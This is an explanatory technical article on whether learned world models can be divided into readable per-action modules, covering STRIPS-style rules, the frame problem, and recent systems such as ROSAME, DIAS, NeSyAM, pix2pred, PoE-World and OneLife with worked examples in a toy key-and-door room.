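# Can learned world models be split into interpretable modules, one for each action?

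## What it means to split a world model by action

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, given its current state and an action. Engineers train world models on records of past interaction, such as robot logs or game play, and use them mainly for planning. A program tries out sequences of actions in the model, compares the predicted results and then acts. The most visible recent examples generate video. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2026, produces a photorealistic scene that stays consistent for up to two minutes and that a user can alter in real time by typing instructions, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that a useful world model has to predict how the environment changes when somebody intervenes in it, so realistic video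 alone is not enough.

Most current world models are single neural networks that take in a state and an action and output a prediction. No part of the network is labelled as describing what a particular action does, such as opening a door. An action module would be a part of the model that describes the effects of one action, or one type of action, in a form that a person can read and check. One reason to want such modules is safety testing. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) start from the proposal to train and test AI agents inside world models before deployment, and ask how to break a large, entangled model into simpler pieces without losing predictive power. Someone who can read the module for opening doors can find a mistake in it without waiting for the mistake to show up in a simulation.

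### States, actions and transitions

In a simple invented world, a robot moves around a room divided into a five-by-five grid of cells. One cell contains a key, and another has a wall with a door that the robot can operate only with the key. The room also has a lamp that switches between on and off with probability 0.1 at each time step, whatever the robot does.

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, complete enough that earlier history doesn't help predict what follows. Here a state has four variables: the robot's cell, whether the robot carries the key, whether the door is open, and whether the lamp is on. The cell has 25 possible values and the last three variables have two each, so there are 25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 states. An action is something the agent can choose to do at a time step. The robot has seven actions: four moves, pick up, toggle door, and do nothing.

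The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the room without the key, the door is closed, and the lamp is off. If the robot moves east, $T$ assigns 0.9 to the state in which only the robot's cell has changed, 0.1 to the state in which the lamp has also come on, and 0 to the other 198 states. A world model is an approximation to $T$ fitted to data.

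Real systems rarely receive the state in this tidy form and instead receive observations, such as camera images. A network called an encoder turns each observation into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that compressed states require less computation and are more useful for planning. However, there may be no single number in the vector that represents the key or the door. Some video models keep no explicit state. They predict the next frame from all earlier frames and append it to the sequence, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes.

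### Doing nothing as the baseline

We describe an action's effect by comparing it with a baseline. The baseline is usually the null action, which means doing nothing. What the environment does under the null action is called its natural dynamics. In the room, the natural dynamics consist only of the lamp's behavior.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, turn the comparison into a definition. Their "world effect" is the change one would expect if the agent, with the same history behind it, did nothing at this step. Their "action effect" is the rest of the change. With $z$ for the latent state,

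$$\Delta z = \Delta z^{\text{world}} + \Delta z^{\text{action}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a block on a tilted surface, where gravity causes part of the motion and the robot's push causes the rest. The equation always holds because the second term is defined as whatever the first does not account for. They call the equation a modelling identity and do not claim that the two effects add up physically.

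Sometimes an action's effect can't be separated from other events. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) describe a table with a glass of water on it. If a robot lifts one side, the water spills. It also spills if an outside event raises the other side, but if both happen at once, it stays in the glass. Compared with doing nothing, lifting the table spills the water when nothing else is happening and prevents a spill when something is raising the other side. This comparison gives a definite effect in each case, but the effect depends on the outside event as well as the action.

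With a baseline one can also say exactly which variables an action touches. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, write $\Psi(s, a)$ for the set of state variables that action $a$ affects in state $s$, which is the effect set, and $a_0$ for the null action. They then assume

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{k} T(s'_k \mid s, b_k),$$

where $b_k$ is $a$ if variable $k$ belongs to the effect set and $a_0$ if it does not. In words, variables in the effect set follow the action, and all the others do what they would have done anyway. Take "toggle door". When the robot stands at the door with the key, the effect set contains the door and nothing else. Everywhere else it is empty, and toggling comes to the same thing as doing nothing. Locality of effects is the assumption that effect sets are small like this one.

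### The split that always exists

The room's transition function can be written as a table with one entry for every combination of action, current state and next state, or 7 × 200 × 200 = 280,000 entries. Grouping the entries by action gives seven tables of 40,000 entries each, which is an exact split by action. Such a split exists for any world with finitely many states and actions because, as Boutilier and colleagues note, one such table fully describes an action so long as its effects don't vary with time. A trained network can also be split this way. Fixing its action input at "toggle door" leaves a function from states to predictions that covers only that action.

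We learn almost nothing from the exercise. In the table for "toggle door", the action makes a difference in only 4 of the 200 rows, those where the robot is at the door with the key in hand, the door is open or closed, and the lamp is on or off. The other 196 rows are the same as in the table for doing nothing. Each of the seven tables also repeats the lamp's behaviour, because it includes any outside events that may occur in the same step as the action. Across all the tables, 99% of the entries are zeros.

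Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, faced the same sort of triviality in setting criteria for saying that a network contains a world model. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves. They see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game, so they add conditions that exclude trivial cases. But their criteria cover only how a network represents states and leave the effects of actions to future work, so a non-trivial split by action needs separate conditions.

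Even the trivial split needs a finite list of actions. A robot arm that takes continuous forces as its commands has no such list, and neither does a user typing free text into Genie 4. In these cases, each module would have to cover a type of action, such as pushing. Training data can also lack action labels. Videos show what happened but often not which action caused it, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out. The model then has to infer something like an action before anyone can sort the data by it.

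### The same room in seven lines

Here is the room again, as six action rules and one law for the lamp.

| Module | Precondition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move north | there is a cell to the north | the robot's cell becomes the one to the north |
| Move south | there is a cell to the south | the robot's cell becomes the one to the south |
| Move east | there is a cell to the east | the robot's cell becomes the one to the east |
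| Move west | there is a cell to the west | the robot's cell becomes the one to the west |
| Pick up | the robot is in the cell where the key lies | the robot carries the key |
| Toggle door | the robot is at the door and carries the key | a closed door opens, an open door closes |
| Lamp (no action) | none | the lamp flips with probability 0.1 |

A precondition is what must hold in a state for the action to have the stated effect. Together with a map of the room, these lines generate all 280,000 entries. The rules are short because, by convention, whatever a rule does not mention stays the same, apart from what the lamp's law changes. The null action therefore needs no rule. Without this convention, each rule would also have to list everything the action leaves unchanged, such as the door and the key when the agent moves east. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

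The saving also appears outside toy rooms with a single key, although the published example is a toy too. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that fetches coffee and mail, with six state variables and 400 states. The full matrix for one action, moving counterclockwise, has 160,000 entries. Giving each variable its own small table reduces this to 66 numbers. They warn that this case is extreme because the variables hardly interact. When the robot also delivers coffee on its rounds, several variables depend on one another, and the count rises to 118.

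### What a useful split has to achieve

A split by action is thus easy to get, but the quality of the split matters. Four requirements distinguish the seven lines from the seven tables. Modules should be small, and each should be limited in what it touches, so the rule for the door should not describe the lamp. They should also be readable, so that a person can work out from the module what will happen. A small module is not necessarily readable, since it could consist of fifty unlabelled numbers.

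The remaining requirement is that the modules be faithful to the model, even where the model is wrong about the world. Suppose the training data for the room never showed the robot trying the door without the key, and the network wrongly predicts that the door opens anyway. The rule in the table is then correct about the room but doesn't describe what the network predicts, so a person who checked the network by reading that rule would miss the error. If the model makes its predictions by running the rules, they match it automatically. Somebody who instead derives the rules from an existing network has to show that the two agree, including in states that are rare in the data.

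Researchers who decompose language models have drawn up a comparable list of requirements. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that a network's parameters can be decomposed in many ways, some more desirable than others. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for simple components that add up to the network's parameters, with only a few mattering on any one input. Those few must also reproduce the output no matter which of the others are removed, which is a much stricter test of faithfulness than matching the output with every component active. But they don't require a component to correspond to an action, so components could meet all their conditions and still be shared between "pick up" and "toggle door". They also examine whether the components are readable after the decomposition instead of making readability a requirement.

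### Cutting by variable or by object

Action is only one way to cut. A factored model predicts each state variable separately from the few variables it depends on. For the room,

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = T(\text{cell}' \mid \text{cell}, a) \; T(\text{key}' \mid \text{cell}, \text{key}, a) \; T(\text{door}' \mid \text{cell}, \text{key}, \text{door}, a) \; T(\text{lamp}' \mid \text{lamp}).$$

Stored as plain tables, the four factors have 4,375, 700, 1,400 and 4 entries, a total of 6,479. The first factor contains all four moves. A reader can learn what changes the door from a single factor, but has to check all four to find everything that "toggle door" does. Boyd and colleagues split a similar grid world more finely. One of their modules tracks only the horizontal position, which responds to left and right but not to up and down, so two actions share a module.

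Splitting the model by object gives the robot, the key, the door and the lamp one module each. In a room this small, that is nearly the same as splitting by variable, because each object has about one variable. In larger worlds the two splits differ, because a ball has a position and a speed that belong together, and thirty lamps can share one law.

The shortest way to divide up a model depends on the world it describes. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a robot that spray-paints ten parts, each of which takes the paint with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. Describing this action variable by variable takes ten numbers, while listing the possible joint outcomes takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. In another case, the robot stumbles in a hallway, where it may drop its coffee and can drop the mail only if it drops the coffee. Here the list of outcomes is more convenient because it shows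 the two losses together, while the variable-by-variable description needs an extra link between coffee and mail.

### Five views and four questions

Researchers differ on which cut to make, and on whether to build it into the model or look for it afterwards. Their work falls into five broad views:

- Learn a separate rule for each action, plus laws for what the world does by itself, as Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, do for simulated tabletop robots.
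- Write the model as computer programs, which may or may not follow the actions: in Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, one small program sets a game character's speed when the action is LEFT, and another makes the character die on touching a skull.
- Keep the neural network but train it so that the effects of actions separate from the natural dynamics, which is the approach of both Zhang and colleagues and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues.
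- Give up the action as the unit and divide the model by object or process, as Boyd and colleagues do.
- Train an undivided model for accuracy and search it afterwards for structure, with tools like those that Bushnaq and colleagues built for language models.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether actions have local effects. If they don't, the rule for one action may be as long as the table it replaces. The second is identifiability, which means that the data determine a single split, so two teams training on the same records would end up with the same modules. The third is whether the modules predict consequences correctly, including over many steps and in situations absent from the data. The fourth is what the modules reveal about the agent. With a perfect rule for the door, a reader could predict what would happen if the robot opened it, but not whether the robot will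 open it.

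## The case for learning a rule for each action

People usually explain an action by its conditions and its result, as in "if you have the key, you can open the door." Planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, have used such rules since the early 1970s. The reasons for building a learned world model this way are largely practical. Someone who suspects the model is wrong about doors can find the rule for opening doors and correct it without changing the others. A general rule about doors also covers doors that were not in the training data.

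These advantages depend on the rules being short, and they are short only because whatever a rule leaves out stays the same.

### Leaving out what doesn't change

Ordinary logic has no such convention, so each rule needs an extra statement for every variable that the action leaves unchanged. Without the lamp, the room has three variables and six actions. Each action changes one variable and leaves two unchanged, so the six rules need twelve extra statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 variables, they would need 99,900 if each action still changed only one variable. This is called the frame problem, which Boutilier and colleagues trace to a 1969 essay by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes.

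STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, avoids the extra statements by building the convention into the meaning of a rule. A state is the set of facts that currently hold. Each action $a$ has a list of preconditions, a list of add effects (facts that become true) and a list of delete effects (facts that stop being true). If the preconditions hold in state $s$, the next state is

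$$s' = (s \setminus \text{Del}(a)) \cup \text{Add}(a).$$

In words, remove the delete effects, put in the add effects, and copy everything else.

A STRIPS rule has the same effects wherever it applies, so "toggle door" needs two rules, one for opening a closed door and one for closing an open one.

| Rule | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle a closed door | robot at the door, robot carries the key, door closed | door open | door closed |
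| Toggle an open door | robot at the door, robot carries the key, door open | door closed | door open |

If the robot has no key, neither rule applies and STRIPS treats the action as unavailable. A world model still has to predict an outcome, usually that nothing changes. STRIPS can't represent the lamp, because classical planning assumes that every action has one certain result. Add and delete lists are also poorly suited to arithmetic, such as increasing a ball's position by its speed, which is one reason other researchers write the rules as programs.

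STRIPS rules normally contain variables in place of particular objects, and such a rule is called an action schema. The standard test bed is the blocks world, in which a gripper stacks blocks on a table. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) use the schema pick-up(x) as an example. It requires that block x has nothing on top of it, that x is on the table, and that the gripper is empty. It adds "holding x" and deletes all three preconditions. Going from five blocks to eight raises the number of possible facts in their blocks world from 36 to 81 and possible actions from 50 to 128, but the schemas stay the same.

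### Actions that can fail

Real grippers sometimes drop things, so a rule often needs several possible results, each with a probability. In one method that Boutilier and colleagues describe, each action has its own dynamic Bayesian network. This is a diagram with the state variables at the current step on one side and at the next step on the other. Arrows show which current variables each next-step variable depends on, and a table gives the probabilities.

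In their office robot example, one action is delivering coffee. Whether somebody is still waiting for coffee at the next step depends on where the robot is (five locations), whether it has coffee, and whether anybody is waiting now. A table with a row for each combination has 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 rows, but there are only three distinct cases. If the robot is in the office with coffee, nobody is left waiting with probability 0.95, and otherwise the coffee has spilled. In every other situation, a person who was waiting still is, and if nobody was waiting, a new request arrives with probability 0.2. A small decision tree can therefore replace the 20 rows. One can also replace the door's table for the action "toggle door", which has 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 rows but only two cases: the door switches if the robot is there with the key, and otherwise it stays as it was.

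However, the network for "toggle door" also needs tables recording that the robot's cell and the key do not change, so the frame problem returns in a milder form. Probabilistic STRIPS operators avoid these tables by listing, for each situation, only the possible sets of changes. But the lists grow when other events can happen during an action. If mail may arrive while the robot delivers coffee, every outcome of the delivery appears twice, once with mail and once without. Boutilier and colleagues show that such events can be modeled separately by applying the action first and the events afterwards. This assumes that the events happen after the action and that the order of the events makes no difference. Under those assumptions, the lamp can have its own law, and the six action rules need not mention it.

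People wrote these models by hand. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, an article that first appeared in 2007, learned them from examples, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Their blocks world is a physics simulation in which piles can fall over and the gripper is unreliable. One of the rules they use as an illustration covers picking up a block X from another block Y. If the hand is empty and Y's height is below ten, then:

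- with probability 0.7, X ends up in the hand and Y has nothing on top of it;
- with probability 0.1, nothing changes;
- with probability 0.2, something else happens.

The action names only X. The rule identifies Y as "the block that X is on", which is called a deictic reference. The rule applies only if there is exactly one such block.

"Something else" is the noise outcome. A collapsing tower can land in a huge number of ways, and Pasula and colleagues decline to list them. In exchange they give up exact probabilities. If $p_{\min}$ is a small constant, the rule only guarantees that the probability of a next state $s'$ is at least

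$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = p_{\min} \, P(\text{noise}) + \sum_i P(s' \mid \text{outcome}_i) \, P(\text{outcome}_i).$$

This tradeoff is sensible for planning, and *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) adopts the format partly because leaving out rare outcomes helps rules to generalize. It is less attractive for safety testing, because a checker probably most wants to know about the collapse of the tower, and the rule records only how often something unlisted happens.

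Pasula and colleagues score each set of rules by adding up the log-probabilities that the rules assign to the examples and subtracting 0.5 for every condition in a rule. The search starts from a single default rule that treats all change as noise, and repeatedly makes whichever edit raises the score most. They work through three examples in which the robot tries to put block B2 on block B1. In two of them, B1 already has a block on top.

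The default rule alone scores −21. Adding one rule for all three examples raises the score to −10.443, but a third of that rule's probability is noise because the rule can't refer to the block on top of B1. Adding that reference raises the score to −10.102, but the rule no longer covers the example in which B1 is clear. A second rule, for clear blocks, brings the score to −4.602 and leaves no noise. The final two rules are easy to read. A block placed on a clear block lands on it, while a block placed on a covered block lands on either the covering block or the table. The search can get stuck at a set of rules that isn't the best, and several sets may fit the data equally well.

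Pasula and colleagues assume that the learner receives a complete and correct description of every state. They call this assumption "ultimately indefensible".

### From images to rules

ROSAME, a system from 2024, learns STRIPS rules from sequences of images, given the action between each image and the next. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, a 2026 paper by its developers, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, explains the method before extending it. People supply the objects, the predicates (properties and relations such as "clear" or "on"), and the name of each action schema with the types of object it involves. They also give the final state of each sequence as a list of facts, but the earlier states only as images. ROSAME has to learn which facts are preconditions of each action and which are effects.

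1. An image network estimates, for every possible fact, the probability $p$ that it holds in the current image.
2. ROSAME looks up the network for the action's schema, since each schema has its own. This network outputs, for every fact about the objects involved, the probabilities that it is a precondition, an add effect ($q_{\text{add}}$) or a delete effect ($q_{\text{del}}$).
3. From these numbers ROSAME predicts the probability of each fact at the next step: $\hat p = p\,(1 - q_{\text{del}}) + (1 - p)\,q_{\text{add}}$.
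4. Training compares $\hat p$ with what the image network reads from the next image, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. A penalty applies if a likely precondition is probably false, and a small bonus favors preconditions over irrelevance.

Suppose the room's robot toggles a closed door. The image network gives "door open" a probability of 0.1, and the schema's network so far gives "door open" a 0.8 chance of being an add effect and no chance of being a delete effect. The predicted probability that the door is open after the action is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If the image network gives "door open" a probability of 0.95 in the next image, training will raise the 0.8. If "carries the key" has a 0.9 chance of being a precondition but only a 0.3 chance of holding in the image, the mismatch is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Training can reduce this by changing how the image network interprets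 the image or by dropping the precondition. After training, anyone can write the most probable role of each fact as a STRIPS rule.

ROSAME needs to know every action, including the objects involved, and needs images that show the whole state. Work from 2026 relaxes these requirements.

### When part of the record is missing

Xi and colleagues removed the action labels, so another network has to infer the action from each pair of neighboring states. Errors in the inferred actions, the image readings and the rules can then easily reinforce one another. For example, the system might confuse lifting a block off the table with lifting it off another block, since the two look almost the same. To counter this, an optimizer takes three or four sequences in each round of training and finds the closest set of states, actions and rules that obeys the logic of STRIPS exactly. The networks then train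 on this corrected version.

Xi and colleagues tested this on five planning domains, one drawn in two visual styles, with 2,000 sequences each. In all six cases, the learned rules matched the true ones exactly, apart from the names of the actions and the order of their arguments. The system correctly identified 81% to 100% of the individual actions, so it can learn the right rules even when it misidentifies nearly a fifth of the actions. In two domains the networks found the correct rules without the optimizer, and in the others the optimizer helped. But the sequences were three to nine steps long, and the optimization gets much harder as they get longer. The system also received the complete first and last state of every sequence.

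In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) gave their system, DIAS, the name of each action but not the objects involved. For a "move", DIAS has to infer from the changes in the state what moved and where. They gave it complete lists of facts instead of images, trained it on a random walk through one small problem per domain, and compared its predictions with the true next states in three larger problems. DIAS learned 9 of 14 domains perfectly in all ten runs, and another three in some runs. The best earlier method, which uses a logic solver, got 6 of 13 right, although it had only one attempt at each.

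Reiter and colleagues also replaced DIAS's lists of add and delete effects with a neural network that can represent more complicated effects, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The number of perfect runs fell from 110 of 140 to 82. Part of the gap may be because they didn't retune the settings for the new version. Still, in worlds that follow STRIPS rules, restricting effects to these lists seems to make learning more reliable.

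The learned rules are harder to read than the original ones because they have many more preconditions. Across the 47 schemas in the 14 domains, the original rules contain 175 preconditions, or fewer than four per rule, while the learned rules contain 2,262, or about 48 per rule. DIAS is designed to find the most restrictive preconditions that fit the data, and the extra preconditions do not harm prediction as long as the rules still cover every valid action. But a person checking a rule would have to find the three or four conditions that matter among dozens that merely happen to hold.

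Errors in the facts are a more serious problem for DIAS. When an average of one random fact per transition was wrong, it learned three domains perfectly in all five runs, but seven others were not learned perfectly in any run. Image networks can make that many mistakes. In one of Xi and colleagues' blocks worlds, the image network gets 97.8% of the 36 facts right, which leaves nearly one error per state. The comparison is rough, because real perception errors are not random and ROSAME works with probabilities instead of true-or-false facts.

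Kikaj and colleagues hid parts of the images. If the gripper is out of view after pick-up(A), the next image may not show that the robot is holding A, but a later image or the final state can reveal it. ROSAME interprets each image separately, so it can't use this evidence well. Their system, NeSyAM, samples whole sequences of states that obey the STRIPS rules and checks them against all the images. They compared the two systems on six visual domains, with the actions known. These domains have 191 possible pairings of an action with a predicate. The predicate is a precondition or effect in 90 of them and irrelevant in the other 101. The table shows how many pairings each system classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

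| Images | Relevant, NeSyAM (of 90) | Relevant, ROSAME (of 90) | Irrelevant, NeSyAM (of 101) | Irrelevant, ROSAME (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 90.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 | 96.3 |
| Random parts hidden | 88.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Parts involved in the action hidden | 89.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 59.0 |

NeSyAM finds nearly everything that belongs in a rule, even with parts of the images hidden, but it also includes most of what doesn't belong. It includes these extra facts partly because the data contain only successful actions. If a fact was true every time the robot picked something up, there is no way to tell from the data whether the action required it. NeSyAM also handles larger problems better than ROSAME. In the blocks world with eight blocks and full visibility, it still gets all 18 relevant pairings right, while ROSAME falls from 18 to about 8. However, NeSyAM takes nearly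 twice as long as ROSAME to train at that size.

### Who supplies the predicates?

The obvious objection is that the rules are readable because people chose the predicates. In each of these 2026 experiments, people gave the system the predicates "clear" and "holding" in advance. Without a predicate for "locked", the system could not learn from any amount of data that a door must be unlocked before it can be opened. Choosing the right predicates is arguably harder than learning the rules.

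Letting the system invent its own vocabulary isn't enough to solve this. Latplan, an earlier system that Xi and colleagues use for comparison, learns from pairs of images without being given predicates. Its rules refer to unlabelled bits in a code that people can't interpret, and the rules work only for a fixed set of objects.

Pasula and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2007. Their algorithm can define new predicates from old ones and keep those that the learned rules use. From "on", it can build "above" and then "the top block of the stack". This last concept is useful because the gripper comes down from above, so an attempt to pick up a block in the middle of a stack usually lifts the top one instead. But the algorithm cannot define "is an eraser" by combining "on" and "table".

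Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, obtained such concepts from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Their system, pix2pred, prompts the model with a few demonstrations to propose facts that might matter. In most of their domains, this yields over 100 candidate predicates. The same model then labels which candidates are true in each image. A search adds predicates one at a time, learns STRIPS-like rules with them, and keeps the few that make planning most efficient. In a table-wiping task, one of the predicates it found was whether anything is on a given table.

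Pix2pred learned rules for a Boston Dynamics Spot robot from 6 human demonstrations of cleaning up and 10 of making juice. It was then tested on tasks with new objects, new rooms or new goals, and a trial counted as a success if the system produced a correct plan. For cleaning up, pix2pred succeeded in 15 of 15 trials, against 11 for a vision-language model that saw the same demonstrations and planned directly. For making juice, pix2pred succeeded in 10 trials and the vision-language model in 5. These samples are small, but pix2pred also did better than earlier approaches on four of five sets of simulated tasks.

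One simulated task, in which a robot assembles burgers, illustrates why rules help. In about half the tests, the robot starts with something already in its hand, which never happens in the demonstrations. The model that plans directly tries to pick up the next ingredient anyway. pix2pred had generated a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner puts the object down first.

Without the selection step, the system had to learn rules over all the candidates at once and failed completely. But selection can remove rare effects along with errors, because Athalye and colleagues discard rules that account for too small a share of the data.

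The objection is weaker now, but it still partly holds. People supplied the predicates for stating goals, a description of every relevant object, and the robot's skills. The new predicates are also only partly readable. A person can check the rule that a table must be clear before the robot wipes it, but a large neural network judges whether the table is clear. Every failure on the real robot came from a wrong judgment of this kind. The networks were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

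The demonstrations also came divided into named skills, such as grasping and wiping. People defined the actions for the other systems too. Pasula and colleagues specified "pick up" and "put on", and even Xi and colleagues, who hid which action occurred, told their system what kinds of action there were. In all of this work, people decide how many action modules there are and what each is for, and the system learns the contents of each module.

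## The case for world models written as programs

Some researchers represent the whole world model as a computer program, which can do the arithmetic that STRIPS rules handle badly. Usually, a language model reads records of states and actions and writes code that reproduces them.

The best argument for writing world models as programs is that people can test the code as well as read it. Suppose the room's program lets the robot open the door without the key. A tester can run the program on every recorded step and compare its predictions with what happened. If the robot once tried the door without the key, the program will predict an open door where the record has a closed one. The tester can then add the missing condition to the door function and run the program on the records again to check that nothing else broke. Correcting a neural network would take more training, which might also change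 its predictions about the lamp.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, emphasizes that the language model only writes the code, which then runs without it. Anyone can therefore repeat a prediction exactly, and each prediction takes little compute. Because the code is itself the world model, it is also automatically a faithful account of how that model makes predictions.

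Replaying the records can only reveal mistakes about situations the robot has tried. If it never tried the door without the key, the program with the mistake and the program without it both pass.

### From one program to hundreds

WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, wrote a single Python program for the whole environment. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) tested it on grid worlds and planning tasks, where it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. But WorldCoder assumed that every action has one certain result, and a single program gets harder to find as the environment gets more complex. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran WorldCoder on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it wrote a program of fewer than 100 lines that wrongly let the player fly.

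Their own system, PoE-World, replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones. "PoE" stands for "product of experts", because the system multiplies the programs' predictions. An object detector first turns a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames into a list of objects with their positions, speeds and contacts. Ten routines then prompt GPT-4o to explain different kinds of change, such as how objects move by themselves or how they appear and disappear.

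One routine, ActionSynthesizer, looks for the effects of an action on objects that are touching other objects. It works on one time step at a time:

1. It describes the step in words. For example, the player is touching a ladder and an unidentified object, and the player's vertical speed changes to −4.
2. The language model lists four possible reasons, each covering a single change. One might be that touching the ladder sets the speed to −4, and another that touching the unidentified object does.
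3. The language model turns each reason into a short Python function that applies only if the agent took the action in question.

At most one of those two reasons needs to be right. PoE-World keeps both functions at this stage and uses the data to decide between them later.

Each function sets one property of one type of object to a definite value. PoE-World converts this into probabilities by giving most of the probability to that value and a little to every alternative. If a function does not set a property, or its condition does not hold, all values of the property count as equally likely. PoE-World then combines the functions:

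$$p(o' \mid h, a) = \prod_f \frac{1}{Z_f} \prod_i p_i(o'_f \mid h, a)^{\theta_i}.$$

Here $o'_f$ is the next value of property $f$, $h$ is the history so far, $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that program's weight. Dividing by $Z_f$ makes the probabilities for each property add up to one. A program with weight 0 has no influence, and one with weight 2 counts as if it appeared twice.

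An optimizer chooses the weights that make the recorded steps most probable, with a penalty on large weights. PoE-World deletes programs whose weight is below 0.01. After the agent has played more, PoE-World writes new programs and fits the weights again.

### Two programs for one door

Here are two programs that PoE-World might plausibly write for the room, in simplified Python:

```python
# Program A
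if action == "toggle door" and robot_at_door:
    next_door = opposite(door)

# Program B
if not carries_key:
    next_door = door
```

Program A leaves out the key. In program B, the door stays as it is whenever the robot has no key. Suppose each program assigns probability 0.9 to the value it sets and 0.1 to the other value, and the fitted weights are 1 for A and 2 for B. The robot stands at the closed door and toggles it.

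| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the key, A × B² | 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 |
| After dividing by the sum | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| With the key, A × B² | 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.225 | 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 |
| After dividing by the sum | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The door probably stays closed without the key and probably opens with it. With equal weights, the model would predict a 50% chance that the door opens without the key. Records of failed attempts lead the optimizer to give B a larger weight.

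The combined model is about right even though program A is wrong. This makes learning easier, because the language model can propose many half-correct programs, but it makes the combined model harder to read. Someone who checked only program A would conclude that the robot can open the door without a key, whereas the combined model gives this a probability of 0.1. To find the combined model's prediction for "toggle door", a reader has to collect every program that sets the door, look up the weights and do the multiplication.

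The two programs also leave out the lamp. In STRIPS, that would mean the lamp stays as it is, but in PoE-World it means that on and off are equally likely. The model therefore needs more programs for the lamp and for everything else that stays the same. This is the frame problem again, although here the language model has to write the extra statements instead of a person.

### How well PoE-World plays

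Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World with a planner on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To score in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to reach a key by getting past ladders, platforms and a moving skull, which takes at least 100 actions. PoE-World's agent got the key, and no other method in the comparison did, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained for 20 million steps. The agent also got the key in a rearranged level with more ladders and skulls, for which it had no demonstration. However, it succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts at the original level and 4 of 9 at the new one.

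In Pong, PoE-World's agent lost by about 12 points on average, while WorldCoder's lost by 17 with the same planner. PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. So the programs help most when there is little data, but PPO played best after much more training.

The predictions were also often wrong in detail. On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. PoE-World got 76% of the individual properties of moving objects right. Planning also depended on learned constraints that rule out impossible positions, such as a player whose feet are not level with the top of a conveyor belt. Removing these constraints left the accuracy almost unchanged but cut the successes to 2 of 9 on each level.

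PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. Each function is short enough to read in a minute, but few people would read all of them, and the model's predictions also depend on the weights. The programs also need a good list of objects. The researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. Choosing the predicates for STRIPS rules presents the same difficulty. A program can leave the images to a learned model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules and state of a world in a program, and a learned video model turns the state into pictures.

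### Laws with conditions and effects

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that combines small programs with the precondition and effect format of classical planning. Its test world is a version of Crafter, a survival game with mining, crafting and zombies. A language model plays a single episode with instructions to discover how the game works. OneLife then prompts a language model to explain each change recorded in the episode with a "law", which has one function for the precondition and another for the effect.

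One law that OneLife learned covers mining. If the player has a pickaxe and takes the action "Do" while facing stone, the player's stone count goes up by one and the stone tile turns to grass. A law can also be random or approximate. One law for skeletons has them move at random, and another has them stay where they are. Both apply in every state, and OneLife combines them with fitted weights in much the same way as PoE-World does.

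OneLife differs from PoE-World mainly in which laws contribute to a prediction. It uses a law only when the law's precondition holds, and only for the properties that the law sets. Fitting then adjusts only the weights of those laws. Khan and colleagues argue that in PoE-World, programs irrelevant to a property add noise to its prediction. But by the formula alone, a program that rates all values as equally likely has no effect, as program B shows when the robot has the key, so it isn't entirely clear why the two methods differ in practice.

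The way weights are fitted makes a difference in practice, at least in Crafter. Khan and colleagues gave each model 7 to 11 candidates for the next state. One was the true state, and the others each broke a rule of the game, for example by including a new pickaxe that the player had no materials for. OneLife ranked the true state first in 18.7% of cases. With the same laws but PoE-World's way of fitting weights, the figure was 10.8%, worse than the 13.0% for the laws with no fitted weights. Random guessing got 8.5%, and WorldCoder never ranked the true state first.

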